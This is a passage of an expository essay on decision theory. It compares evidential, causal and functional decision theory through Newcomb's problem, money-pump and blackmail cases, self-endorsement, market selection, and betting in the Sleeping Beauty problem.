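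If the predictor studies people closely enough to stay 99% accurate whatever theory they adopt, Δ is 0.98 and EDT leads by $979,000. If she looks only at traits their theory doesn't affect, such as age or sex, Δ is 0 and CDT leads by $1,000.

EDT's own condition for one-boxing has the same threshold but applies it to the *correlation* between act and prediction. EDT recommends one-boxing when the chance of a two-boxing prediction is more than x/z (0.001) higher among people who two-box than among people who one-box. Sjölander's metric favours EDT when the *effect* of the theory on the prediction is greater than 0.001. A predictor can produce a strong correlation without any such effect, and then EDT recommends one-boxing but the metric does not favour EDT.

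A theory that tells people to randomize may beat both one-boxing and two-boxing. Suppose the predictor knows how likely each person is to two-box and always predicts the more likely choice. Someone who two-boxes 49% of the time will then always find the million, and she averages $1,000,490. Sjölander shows that randomizing may also be best if the chance of a two-boxing prediction instead rises smoothly with the chance of two-boxing. The best chance of two-boxing is then the one at which a slight increase would gain as much on average from the $1,000 as it would lose from the million.

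### The same thousand people, scored twice

Suppose that 1,000 people face the boxes, of whom 500 follow EDT and 500 follow CDT. A gene inclines people towards EDT, and 495 of the EDT followers carry it, compared with 5 of the CDT followers. None of the 1,000 knows who carries it. The predictor looks only at the gene and fills the opaque box only for carriers. If followers of EDT take one box and followers of CDT take both, the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

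| | Followers of EDT | Followers of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers (box full) | 495 people get $1,000,000 | 5 people get $1,001,000 |
| Non-carriers (box empty) | 5 people get nothing | 495 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The averages in the table are the scores we get by conditioning. To intervene instead, imagine a policy-maker who makes all 1,000 people follow EDT. This doesn't change their genes, so 500 boxes are full and 500 are empty. If everyone takes one box, the average is $500,000. If the policy-maker makes them all follow CDT, everyone collects an extra $1,000 and the average is $501,000.

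| Way of scoring | EDT | CDT | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the theory | $990,000 | $11,000 | EDT, by $979,000 |
| Intervening on the theory | $500,000 | $501,000 | CDT, by $1,000 |

Both rows follow from the same facts about the same people, and an evidential and a causal decision theorist would agree on all four figures. Scoring theories instead of acts doesn't settle their disagreement, because they still disagree about whether EDT deserves credit for the gene, just as they disagreed about whether a one-boxer deserves credit for the full box.

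In the second row, where the policy-maker intervenes, the predictor is right about only half of the people, so an evidential decision theorist can fairly say that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The theorist can add that the 500 people who found an empty box relied on statistics that the intervention had made obsolete. Sjölander's first assumption requires their beliefs to match the averages in the actual population, not the averages after the intervention. If they had known how they came to follow EDT, they would have known that taking one box was no longer a sign of having the gene, and following EDT would have meant taking both boxes.

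Conditioning, for its part, can reward people for nothing they do. A follower of EDT who knows which theory she follows can be 99% sure that she has the gene, and therefore that her box is full, whatever she chooses. EDT then values taking both boxes at $991,000 and taking one at $990,000. If all the followers of EDT in the original population noticed this, everyone would two-box. Yet conditioning would still give EDT a score of $991,000 and CDT a score of $11,000, although their followers now make the same choice. EDT would get the credit for a gene, much as Wells's Blue got rich from having blue eyes. (In Sjölander's model this doesn't happen, because he defines EDT so that its followers rely on averages for the whole population and make no use of knowing their own theory.)

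### Is the policy-maker's question the one that matters?

A defender of Sjölander's metric could answer that people do intervene on theories. Teachers, legislators and engineers have some influence over how others make decisions, and they want to know what will happen if they use that influence. If a metric helps them, it may not matter that philosophers can think of another one.

This has some merit, because evidential and causal decision theorists would usually agree about the policy-maker's question. Suppose a minister of education must decide which theory the schools will teach the thousand people in the example. Her choice of syllabus, like the coin toss in a drug trial, is correlated only with what it causes, so it gives her no evidence about who carries the gene, even if she follows EDT herself. She therefore expects the same averages as a causal decision theorist would: $501,000 if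 the schools teach CDT, and $500,000 if they teach EDT and the pupils keep relying on the old statistics.

But the agreement depends on the minister not facing a Newcomb problem herself. Suppose that last year a predictor who is 99% accurate about ministers filled every pupil's box if and only if the predictor expected the minister to choose EDT. A minister who follows EDT now expects her pupils to average $990,000 if she chooses EDT and $11,000 if she chooses CDT. A minister who follows CDT reasons that the boxes are already full or empty, so teaching CDT will earn each pupil another $1,000. The two ministers would have to settle the original dispute before they could agree on what to teach, so the policy-maker's question is neutral only when nothing predicts the policy-maker's choice.

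Even in those cases, the answer gives neither side much reason to change its mind about individual choices. If the predictor responds to people's theories and Δ is 0.98, a causal decision theorist can vote for schools to teach EDT and still think the graduates choose irrationally when they leave the $1,000 behind. If Δ is 0, an evidential decision theorist can vote for CDT and still think taking one box is excellent news for someone facing the boxes who doesn't know whether she has the gene. Sjölander's score passes the ranking test, and the policy-maker can often apply it without taking sides, but it fails the requirement that the losing side have a reason to accept the verdict.

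Sjölander doesn't expect everyone to accept his framework, and asks critics to propose an equally explicit metric. That seems fair, even if no such metric can end the dispute. Someone who says only that EDT "wins" in Newcomb's problem leaves it unclear whether she means the $990,000 or the $500,000. Writing down a formula would show which sense of "if" she is using.

### How the predictor makes her predictions

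The value of Δ depends on what the predictor looks at, which philosophers usually leave open. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames this lack of detail for the failure to reach a consensus in fifty-seven years. A predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect for EDT and CDT to disagree, and Neal argues that ordinary statistics could achieve useful accuracy today, using facts such as people's ages, grades and birthplaces. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes in such scenarios, and he hopes this will be clear to everyone once they see how the predictions are made.

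A predictor who uses only facts like these is close to the one in the gene example. But Neal would not accept that example as a Newcomb problem for someone who knows which theory she follows. One of his conditions is that nothing a participant knows, including private facts such as having hated her decision theory course, should change her probability that the prediction is correct, given her choice. A follower of EDT who knows that she is one violates this condition, because she should be 99% sure that the prediction is correct if she takes one box but only 1% sure if she takes both. The condition protects EDT's case for one-boxing from the objection that the participant already has better evidence about the box than her choice could give her.

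Neal treats almost perfect predictors separately, arguing that a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may be impossible. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious, and a participant, like the agent in the Bomb case, couldn't be sure she wasn't the simulation. Her choice might then cause the box to be full or empty. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reports that many followers of FDT defend one-boxing in this way, but Neal points out that followers of CDT can reason the same way.

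The calculation is easy if she cares only about how much the real participant wins. Suppose her credence that she is the simulation is 1/2. If she is the simulation, one-boxing gains the real participant $1,000,000. If she is the real participant, one-boxing costs her $1,000. CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is better if her credence that she is the simulation is above about 1 in 1,000. Neal shows that choosing at random may be best if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

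If the predictor works by simulating the person, conditioning and intervening rank one-boxing and two-boxing theories in the same order, because a person's theory determines what her simulation does, and the simulation determines the prediction. Under both ways of scoring, people with a one-boxing theory get about a million dollars. But the scores agree because the simulation's choice causally determines what is in the box. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem excludes any such causal influence, and Neal acknowledges that some people will say the case breaks the rules for that reason.

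For statistical predictors, where the scores still conflict, Neal appeals to common-sense intuitions about concrete cases. He introduces a simpler "impersonal" version of the problem to help readers apply their causal intuitions from everyday decisions. His scenarios make it much clearer what a causal decision theorist would hold fixed and why. But an evidential decision theorist who knows exactly how the statistics work, though not what they imply about her, can still point out that people who take one box leave with more money.

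## Sure losses, self-endorsement and success in competition

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to average people's winnings, but neither side thinks an agent should hand over money for nothing. A weaker standard would be only whether somebody can lead a theory's followers into a needless loss. Newcomb's problem doesn't test this, since even two-boxers gain $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which followers of causal decision theory lose money although they could have walked away.

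### Two boxes for sale

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. She is right 75% of the time, both of them know this, and the buyer has no coin or other source of randomness she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the money, so buyers average

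0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT and FDT therefore recommend buying nothing. On CDT, the buyer must ignore what his choice would reveal about the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities, before he decides, that the seller expected him to buy the first box or the second, and let p₀ be his probability that she expected him to buy neither. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. By CDT's formula, that box is worth at least

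0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

A causal decision theorist can object that the −$0.25 is calculated with probabilities conditional on the act, which he rejects as weights. He can add that people who refuse to buy also miss out. The seller usually foresees a refusal and fills both boxes, so if her mistakes are split evenly between the boxes, refusers would have made about $1.63 on average by buying one box. But as with the $90 in Gallow's envelope X, people who try to collect this money usually find that it isn't there.

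The sale is even more awkward for CDT than Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who gets only $1,000 doesn't regret her choice, because she believes one-boxing would have got her nothing. A buyer with an empty box would have done better to refuse, even by CDT's way of comparing acts, and he knew beforehand that he would probably regret buying. The seller also profits, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives money away.

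### A certain loss of 20 cents

Since the two camps disagree about what to expect, Oesterheld and Conitzer also look for a Dutch book, a series of offers that leads the agent to a guaranteed loss. With a perfect predictor, the sale is already a Dutch book, because every buyer pays $1 for an empty box. They add an earlier decision to make the loss certain when the predictor is imperfect.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he knows that he will buy one if he gets the chance. On Monday he judges that purchase as he would a stranger's, so he expects it to lose him $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, which is a sure loss, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

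This loss can be shown without relying on a disputed probability. Two-boxers say that one-boxers, too, are certain to end up $1,000 worse off than if they had taken both boxes, but that comparison holds the contents of the boxes fixed, and one-boxers reject it. The comparison between losing 20 cents and losing nothing doesn't depend on what is in the boxes.

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the reply that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough to run the scheme. A seller who is right 55% of the time can put in $2.10 instead of $3. CDT still assigns one of the boxes an expected value at least 5 cents above its price, and buyers lose 5.5 cents on average. Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost against human opponents,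 over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer could avoid the loss by tossing a coin to choose a box, but CDT never ranks the coin toss strictly above the better-looking box. If the seller empties both boxes whenever she sees him reach for a coin, CDT recommends against tossing it.

Another reply is that choices made at different times don't have to fit together. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni 2024) mentions time-slice rationality, the view that a person today and the same person tomorrow are separate decision-makers. On this view, Monday's buyer sensibly protects himself from Tuesday's buyer, and neither makes a mistake. Followers of EDT also disagree with their later selves, since they would pay, before seeing into the transparent boxes, to commit themselves to leaving the $1,000.

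Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the comparison but think CDT fares worse in it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can no longer influence the box's contents once the predictor has studied her, which explains why CDT gives different advice before and after. Similarly, when the boxes are transparent, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents once she has seen them. Between Monday and Tuesday, by contrast, the buyer only goes from predicting his choice to making it, without losing any such influence or evidence.

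This is a real difference, but followers of EDT suffer needless losses as well. In Wells's game, a follower of EDT pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light and then takes the box for free. However the coin landed, she ends up exactly $2,000 poorer than if she had looked and then taken the box for free, and beforehand she agrees that neither plan is evidence about the coin. All she can say is that the light would have changed her evidence. (Conitzer had earlier published a Dutch book against followers of EDT in Sleeping Beauty's position.)

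Some causal decision theorists would rather amend their theory. One amendment requires that a choice still look best once the agent is sure of making it, but none of the buyer's options meets this requirement. If he is sure he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure he will refuse, both look full. Under another amendment, he follows on Tuesday whatever policy he would have committed to on Monday. That saves the 20 cents, but it doesn't help when the sale involves only one decision. It also makes the advice depend on trivial matters. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her on Friday and she sees Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under this amendment she should take one box, because on Thursday she would have committed to doing so. If she had no decision to make on Thursday, she should take both.

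A third amendment does work. The buyer can hold a set of probability distributions instead of one, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is. If he judges each act by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the worst case is $1,000 for two-boxing and $0 for one-boxing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is a stronger argument than observing that one-boxers end up richer, because the buyer does badly by a standard he himself accepts. But it isn't an argument for one-boxing, since a two-boxer can answer it by giving up the demand for precise probabilities.

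### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein bring a similar charge against EDT. In their example, an AI agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. She explains all this in the letter without revealing which of the two is true.

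If the agent follows EDT, it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. So it pays. CDT recommends refusing, because the payment can't affect the scandal. The results for the two kinds of agent are as follows:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Gets the letter, loses $100 million | No letter, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
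| Agent who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Payers are never better off than refusers and are nearly always $100 million worse off. The researcher, like the seller of boxes, has good reason to look for people to exploit.

The defence is the one Ahmed gave for the baseball bets. Among agents who have received the letter, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million, so on the evidence the agent has when it chooses, paying goes with the smaller loss. The agent would have preferred to be a refuser before the letter arrived, but it now has evidence it lacked then.

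Followers of FDT avoid both the sale and the blackmail. But in the Bomb case they choose to burn to death when paying $100 would certainly have saved them, and they defend this choice on the grounds that people with their policy rarely see a bomb. All three theories can therefore lead to a loss that looks needless from some point in time. A rule against needless losses has to specify that point, and the theories disagree about which one matters.

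### Would an agent keep its own theory?

An agent who foresees such losses may want to become a different kind of agent. This suggests judging a decision theory by whether an agent who follows it would keep it if able to switch to any other. This standard requires no outside measure of success. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post, one participant calls the property of meeting it self-endorsement. Philosophers have a similar notion, self-recommendation, on which a theory passes if it counts itself among the theories an agent may use.

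CDT fails this test when the agent expects to meet predictors or copies of itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent who will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, a follower of CDT should rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will cooperate. After the copying, it should not make this change, because the change would no longer affect the copy.

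CDT therefore recommends a successor that takes one box if the predictor studies it after the rewriting and both boxes if she studied it before, which means the successor doesn't follow FDT. Soares and Fallenstein show how a blackmailer could exploit this. Suppose a researcher already has the agent's original program and is deciding whether to release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent still has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, but if it follows CDT it won't, because the researcher is studying the old program and nothing the agent does now can change that. It might even pay up to $49 million to stop somebody from making the change.

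Followers of EDT are also unstable, but whether they want to change depends on what they have learned, not on what they can still cause. An ordinary Newcomb problem gives them no reason to change, even if the predictor has already studied them, because they expect to take one box anyway. But before they see into transparent boxes, they should want to become agents who would leave the $1,000, and before they receive a blackmail letter, they should want to become agents who would refuse to pay. Once they have looked or read the letter, they no longer want this.

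Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT is, so far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems". A follower of FDT who receives a blackmail letter imagines that if she refused, she would never have received it, so she has no wish to switch to CDT. The mind reader who rewards would-be two-boxers gives her an excellent reason to change theories, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't count that case as fair.

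An updateless agent approves of itself almost by definition, since it already does what it would have committed itself to doing. But its approval depends on the beliefs it started with. In the earlier case of the blackmailer who demands $1,000, refusing is the better policy only if she mistakes refusers for payers less than 0.1% of the time. An updateless agent that starts out believing the rate is 0.05% will refuse, and one that starts out believing it is 0.2% will pay. Each endorses its own policy over the other's, although at least one of them is losing money by its choice.

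Evidence need not bring them together. Yudkowsky points out in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updateless agents don't refuse to learn; they respond to information in the way their earlier selves would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but replies that the starting beliefs also determine which information an agent will respond to, and that no rule for choosing this information works for all starting beliefs. This can lead to bad outcomes when such agents meet. Suppose two of them play chicken, where each does best by standing firm while the other yields, but both do terribly if neither yields. If each starts out confident that the other will yield to a firm commitment, both will commit and crash by following policies they fully endorsed.

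Self-endorsement is easy to test without taking sides, because each theory's follower uses that theory's own formula to decide whether to keep it. It is less clear why failing should count against a theory. A causal decision theorist can agree that she would benefit from changing her theory before meeting a predictor, much as she might benefit from taking a pill that made her stubborn before a negotiation, without concluding that the new theory or the stubbornness is rational. Passing also does little to support a theory, since even alphabetical decision theory, which picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, tells its follower to choose "keep" over "switch".

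### Who ends up with the power?

A more practical test is to imagine a free market of many intelligent agents who make decisions in different ways, and ask which would come to control the most resources. People have proposed this as a test of the independence axiom, the principle that a preference between two gambles shouldn't change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The same test could compare CDT with EDT. It is attractive because people can count resources whichever theory they hold.

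A judge who ranks decision theories by the power their followers gain still has to decide how to measure power. Suppose agents can bet repeatedly on an event with a 60% chance of happening, doubling their stake if they win and losing it if they don't. Bold agents always stake everything they have, and cautious agents always stake a fifth. After 20 bets, the bold agents have on average 38 times their original wealth, and the cautious ones about 2.2 times. But only about one bold agent in 27,000 has any money left, while a typical cautious agent is 50% richer than at the start. The bold agents win if power means average resources, but the cautious ones win if it means the chance of being rich at the end. A judge who averages resources will therefore tend to favor agents who maximize expected resources.

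The result also depends on the market. In a complete market, people can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that a consumer's long-run survival in such a market depends only on her beliefs and her discount factor, which measures how much she values the future relative to the present. Other things being equal, a complete market favours people who learn by Bayesian updating and whose initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. When markets are incomplete, what people want can affect who survives, and the market may no longer select for accurate beliefs.

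The discount factor also shows why power is a doubtful measure of rationality. Impatient people can disappear from such an economy because they spend their money early, as they prefer to. Power is useful for most goals, but an agent who wants something other than power will eventually have to use up power to get it.

Blume and Easley compare beliefs, not decision theories. A small experiment from 2026, described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, comes closer to a contest between CDT and EDT. The researchers trained a language model, Kimi K2.6, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Both players got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. For each version of the game, the researchers sampled 16 answers from the model, scored each by how it would do on average against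 the other 15, and reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. The scoring works out like this:

| Group of 16 answers | Score of each cooperator | Score of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 1 | – |
| Half cooperate | −0.07 | 1.07 |
| All defect | – | 0 |

In any mixed group, defectors score above the average and cooperators score below it. Training therefore strengthened the reasoning that leads to defection, even though a group of defectors scores lower than a group of cooperators. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT, and only 2 switched the other way.

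The researchers designed the games to make this effect easy to produce, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training. The experiment is also flawed as a test of decision theories. CDT won because the researchers compared each answer with others in its own group. If they had compared whole groups, the cooperators would have won. An evidential decision theorist would say that only the comparison between groups accounts for copies choosing alike, while a causal decision theorist would say that a single player can't choose for her group.

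### Four things that "winning" could mean

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude more generally that no sense of "winning" offers much guidance on its own. They consider four senses of the word, and discuss beliefs as well as decisions.

Winning might mean avoiding strategies that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. The classic arguments about such losses show that a person is open to them unless she behaves as if maximizing expected utility with some probabilities or other. They don't show which probabilities she should have, or that she should calculate with any. She could even hold a set of probability distributions and rule out only the plans that every distribution in the set rates as worse than some alternative. If she keeps reconsidering her plans in this way, she also has to rule out those that were clearly bad from her earlier point of view, as was acknowledged in reply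 to a commenter. She is then safe from sure losses, but many different plans remain open to her.

Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some proofs show that someone who tries many strategies, keeps track of the results and sticks with the best will eventually do about as well as possible. These proofs assume that she can see how well she has done and can keep trying. Neither assumption holds in Clifton and DiGiovanni's work on preventing disasters from advanced AI, because they can't observe whether an action prevented a catastrophe centuries from now, and some mistakes would leave no chance to try again.

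A third possibility is to rely on whatever has worked in the past, but past success matters only if its causes still operate. Trusting intuition may be a good way to judge people but a bad way to pick shares, and seeing why requires some view about how intuition works. If past success also has to justify that view, the argument is circular.

Finally, people sometimes say that a theory wins when it recommends what already seemed right to them. For example, someone may feel that refusing to pay in the evidential blackmail case is obviously winning, and count that in CDT's favour. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this abandons the idea of judging a theory by its results. They seem right, although such intuitions might still be another kind of evidence for a theory. They conclude that people also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as a preference for simple hypotheses.

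One reader knew of no one, on LessWrong or in academic philosophy, who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to determine what to do, and agreed with another reader that it was unclear whom the essay was arguing with. This criticism is fair to the first part of the essay, which names no such person, but less fair to the essay as a whole. Another commenter, explaining the essay's background, said that many people in the LessWrong community think one-boxing is objectively better because one-boxers get more money. Yudkowsky's motto that rational agents should win encourages that view, as does his and Soares's claim that FDT outperforms its rivals.

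## What bets show about credences in Sleeping Beauty

The highest price someone will pay for a lottery ticket usually shows how likely she thinks it is to win. If she will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it wins, her credence that it will win is about 0.3. We can try the same test on Sleeping Beauty with a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads.

Suppose a seller offers her one of these tickets at every waking for x dollars, and she always buys. After heads she buys one ticket and gains 1 − x. After tails she buys two and loses 2x. Before the experiment, her average gain is

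1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × 2x = 1/2 − 3x/2

so she breaks even at a price of 1/3. Now suppose the seller settles only once per experiment, by refunding any ticket bought on a Tuesday. Her average gain is then

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x

and she breaks even at 1/2.

Thirders may like the first rule and halfers the second, but neither rule shows what Beauty should believe on waking, because she can do both calculations on Sunday, when everyone agrees that her credence in heads is 1/2. The first price is lower only because she would buy the losing ticket twice. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar point against the thirders' tally of wakings. If a game pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails, about a third of the winnings over many plays come from heads, but nobody concludes that heads has a probability of 1/3. A thirder can answer that wakings differ from dollars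 because Beauty might be in any of the three wakings. That may be right, but it is an argument about belief that doesn't depend on ticket prices.

### Four prices for one ticket

To find out what Beauty would actually pay on waking, we need her decision theory as well as her credence. A follower of CDT considers only the ticket in front of her. A follower of EDT assumes that if she buys now, she also buys at the other waking, if there is one, because she will be in exactly the same state of mind. After tails she therefore expects to lose 2x, not x. Setting the expected gain to zero gives the highest price each person will accept:

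| Beauty on waking | Expected gain from buying, with a ticket sold at every waking | Highest price | Highest price with Tuesday refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Halfer, EDT | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × 2x | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Thirder, CDT | 1/3 × (1 − x) − 2/3 × x | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Thirder, EDT | 1/3 × (1 − x) − 2/3 × 2x | 1/5 | 1/3 |

In the last column, a follower of CDT reasons that her purchase matters only if it is Monday. If she is a halfer, she assigns credence 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to tails on Monday, so she pays up to 2/3. If she is a thirder, she assigns 1/3 to each and pays up to 1/2. A follower of EDT expects to lose x after tails whatever day it is, since buying now means she also buys on Monday.

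Under both rules, halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT pay exactly the break-even price, so someone who pays up to 1/3 when the seller offers a ticket at every waking could be either. Halfers who follow CDT pay too much, and thirders who follow EDT turn down tickets that would make them money. This is because tails leads to two wakings, so a losing ticket costs twice as much over the whole experiment. Thirders account for this in their credence and followers of EDT account for it in the payoff, so a thirder who follows EDT counts it twice and a halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it.

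### Hitchcock's Dutch book

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock described a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone who makes the first kind of mistake. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs $15 and pays $30 on tails. At each waking he sells her another that costs $10 and pays $20 on heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout and she bets accordingly, she will consider each bet fair and take it for a tiny bonus.

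| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | – | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Hitchcock makes sure that the bookmaker knows no more than Beauty does, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed bookmaker. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes when Beauty does and takes the same drug, so he never knows what day it is and has to offer the same bet every time.

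This condition also rules out a similar trick against thirders. Suppose Beauty pays $15 on Sunday for a bet that returns $30 on heads, and then $20 on Monday for a bet that returns $30 on tails. She loses $5 however the coin landed. But this loss is guaranteed only if the bookmaker offers the second bet on Monday alone. If he also offered it on Tuesday, she would come out $5 ahead after tails. And if she knew that he offered it only on Mondays, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday. Her credence in tails would then drop from 2/3 to 1/2, and she would refuse the bet.

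### When people shouldn't bet on what they believe

Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, accept that Beauty can avoid the loss only by betting as if her credence in heads were 1/3. They deny that this is a reason to have that credence.

In their simplest example, a bookmaker offers you an even bet on a coin that has already landed. The money on both sides is real if the coin landed tails, but somebody has swapped it all for perfect forgeries if the coin landed heads. You should refuse to bet on heads, because you could lose real money but could win just worthless paper. Yet the offer looks the same either way, so you should give heads a credence of 1/2.

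Their second example is closer to Sleeping Beauty. After tails, you get two real offers of an even bet on heads, one after the other. After heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, and you don't know which is which. You might therefore be facing the first or second real offer after tails, the real offer after heads or the hallucination, each with a probability of 1/4. With a stake of $10, accepting is worth

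1/4 × (−$10) + 1/4 × (−$10) + 1/4 × $10 + 1/4 × $0 = −$2.50

so you should refuse, although your credence in heads is 1/2. If we replace the hallucination with sleep and add amnesia, we have Beauty's situation. In all these cases, Bradley and Leitgeb say, the size or existence of the bet depends on how the coin landed, and the person betting can't detect this.

The examples show that the odds at which someone should bet can differ from her credence, but their bearing on Sleeping Beauty is less clear. If the person in the second example learned that her offer was real, she should lower her credence in heads to 1/3, because only one of the three real offers follows heads. Beauty knows that she isn't hallucinating. Thirders will say that she is like someone who has just learned that the offer is real, and halfers will say that she has learned nothing, which is what they disagreed about in the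 first place.

Bradley and Leitgeb also have to explain why a halfer would refuse Hitchcock's waking bet, so they add the expected value of a bet on Tuesday, which can only lose, to that of the fair bet on Monday. That sum is right for a plan covering the whole experiment, but a halfer who follows CDT weighs only the current bet when she wakes. She sees an equal probability of winning or losing $10, and so no reason to refuse.

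### Which credence goes with which decision theory?

An evidential decision theorist has a reason to add the two bets together. Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that evidential decision theorists would value bets in this experiment differently, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust later used the point against Hitchcock. If Beauty is a halfer who follows EDT, she expects the waking bet to gain $10 after heads and lose $20 after tails. Her expected loss is $5, so she refuses the bet.

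Briggs generalized this in 2010. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains the proof with a formula. Let P(W) be the probability that a halfer gives to a possible world W, N the number of times Beauty wakes in that world, and X what a single bet pays there. Halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT both accept a bet exactly when

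Σ P(W) × N × X > 0

For a follower of EDT, N comes from the number of times she expects to make the bet. For a thirder, it comes from the extra credence she gives to worlds with more wakings. Briggs proved that nobody who bets in this way is open to a Dutch book, as long as Beauty has the same information at every waking. (Briggs found the same pairing for scores that measure the accuracy of credences.)

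Thirders who follow EDT are vulnerable, though. The table above shows that they would sell tickets on heads for 20 cents each. Suppose Beauty makes an even $15 bet on heads on Sunday and then sells 25 of these tickets at each waking, for $5 per waking. She loses $5 overall however the coin lands. After heads, she wins $15 on the bet but loses $20 on the tickets. After tails, she loses $15 on the bet and makes only $10 on the tickets.

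Dutch books therefore count against two of the four combinations, leaving one halfer and one thirder combination. A causal decision theorist can use them to argue for 1/3, and an evidential decision theorist can use them to argue for 1/2. Zhang makes a similar argument to the second, claiming that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem and that thirders, rather than halfers, can be exploited.

Halfers who follow Lewis are vulnerable to a Dutch book under both CDT and EDT. Draper and Pust devised one in which the bookmaker first tells Beauty that it is Monday. On Lewis's view, she should then raise her credence in heads to 2/3, so she should be willing to pay $20 for a bet that returns $30 on heads. If she also bought Hitchcock's Sunday bet, she loses $5 whatever happens. CDT and EDT agree about the Monday bet because she knows she will make it only once. Double-halfers, who keep their credence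 at 1/2 on learning the day, refuse the Monday bet.

### A Newcomb problem in disguise

Someone could also admit that halfers who follow CDT lose money and deny that they are irrational. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, defends them by comparing Beauty's situation with a game for two people who don't care about each other. Each has a closed box. After heads, both boxes contain $60, and after tails, both are empty. A player who opens her box keeps any money in it but pays $40 if it is empty. She must pay another $40 if the other player opens an empty box. Her average payoffs are:

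| | The other player opens | The other player doesn't open |
|---|---|---|
| She opens | −$10 | $10 |
| She doesn't open | −$20 | $0 |

Opening the box leaves her $10 better off whatever the other player does, but both would do better if neither opened. If the other player is her clone, and so almost certain to choose as she does, EDT recommends leaving the box closed and CDT recommends opening it.

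If Beauty is a halfer and can pay $40 at each waking for a bet that returns $100 on heads, her payoffs are those in the table, with herself on the other day as the other player. A second bet, which costs $65 and pays $140 on tails, turns her average loss of $10 into a certain loss of $5. Schwarz thinks she should still accept the $40 bet. She can't control what she does on the other day, and if she expects to bet then, refusing now would lower her expected payoff from −$5 to −$15. Followers of EDT do better because each of them has, in effect, a partner who also refuses.

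A commenter objected that Beauty, unlike the clones, is a single person who will really lose the money. Schwarz replied that if refusing were rational, Beauty could be confident that she would also refuse on the other day. Accepting now would then cost her only $40 after tails and gain her $60 after heads, so she should accept after all. The commenter conceded that CDT implies this, but not that CDT is right.

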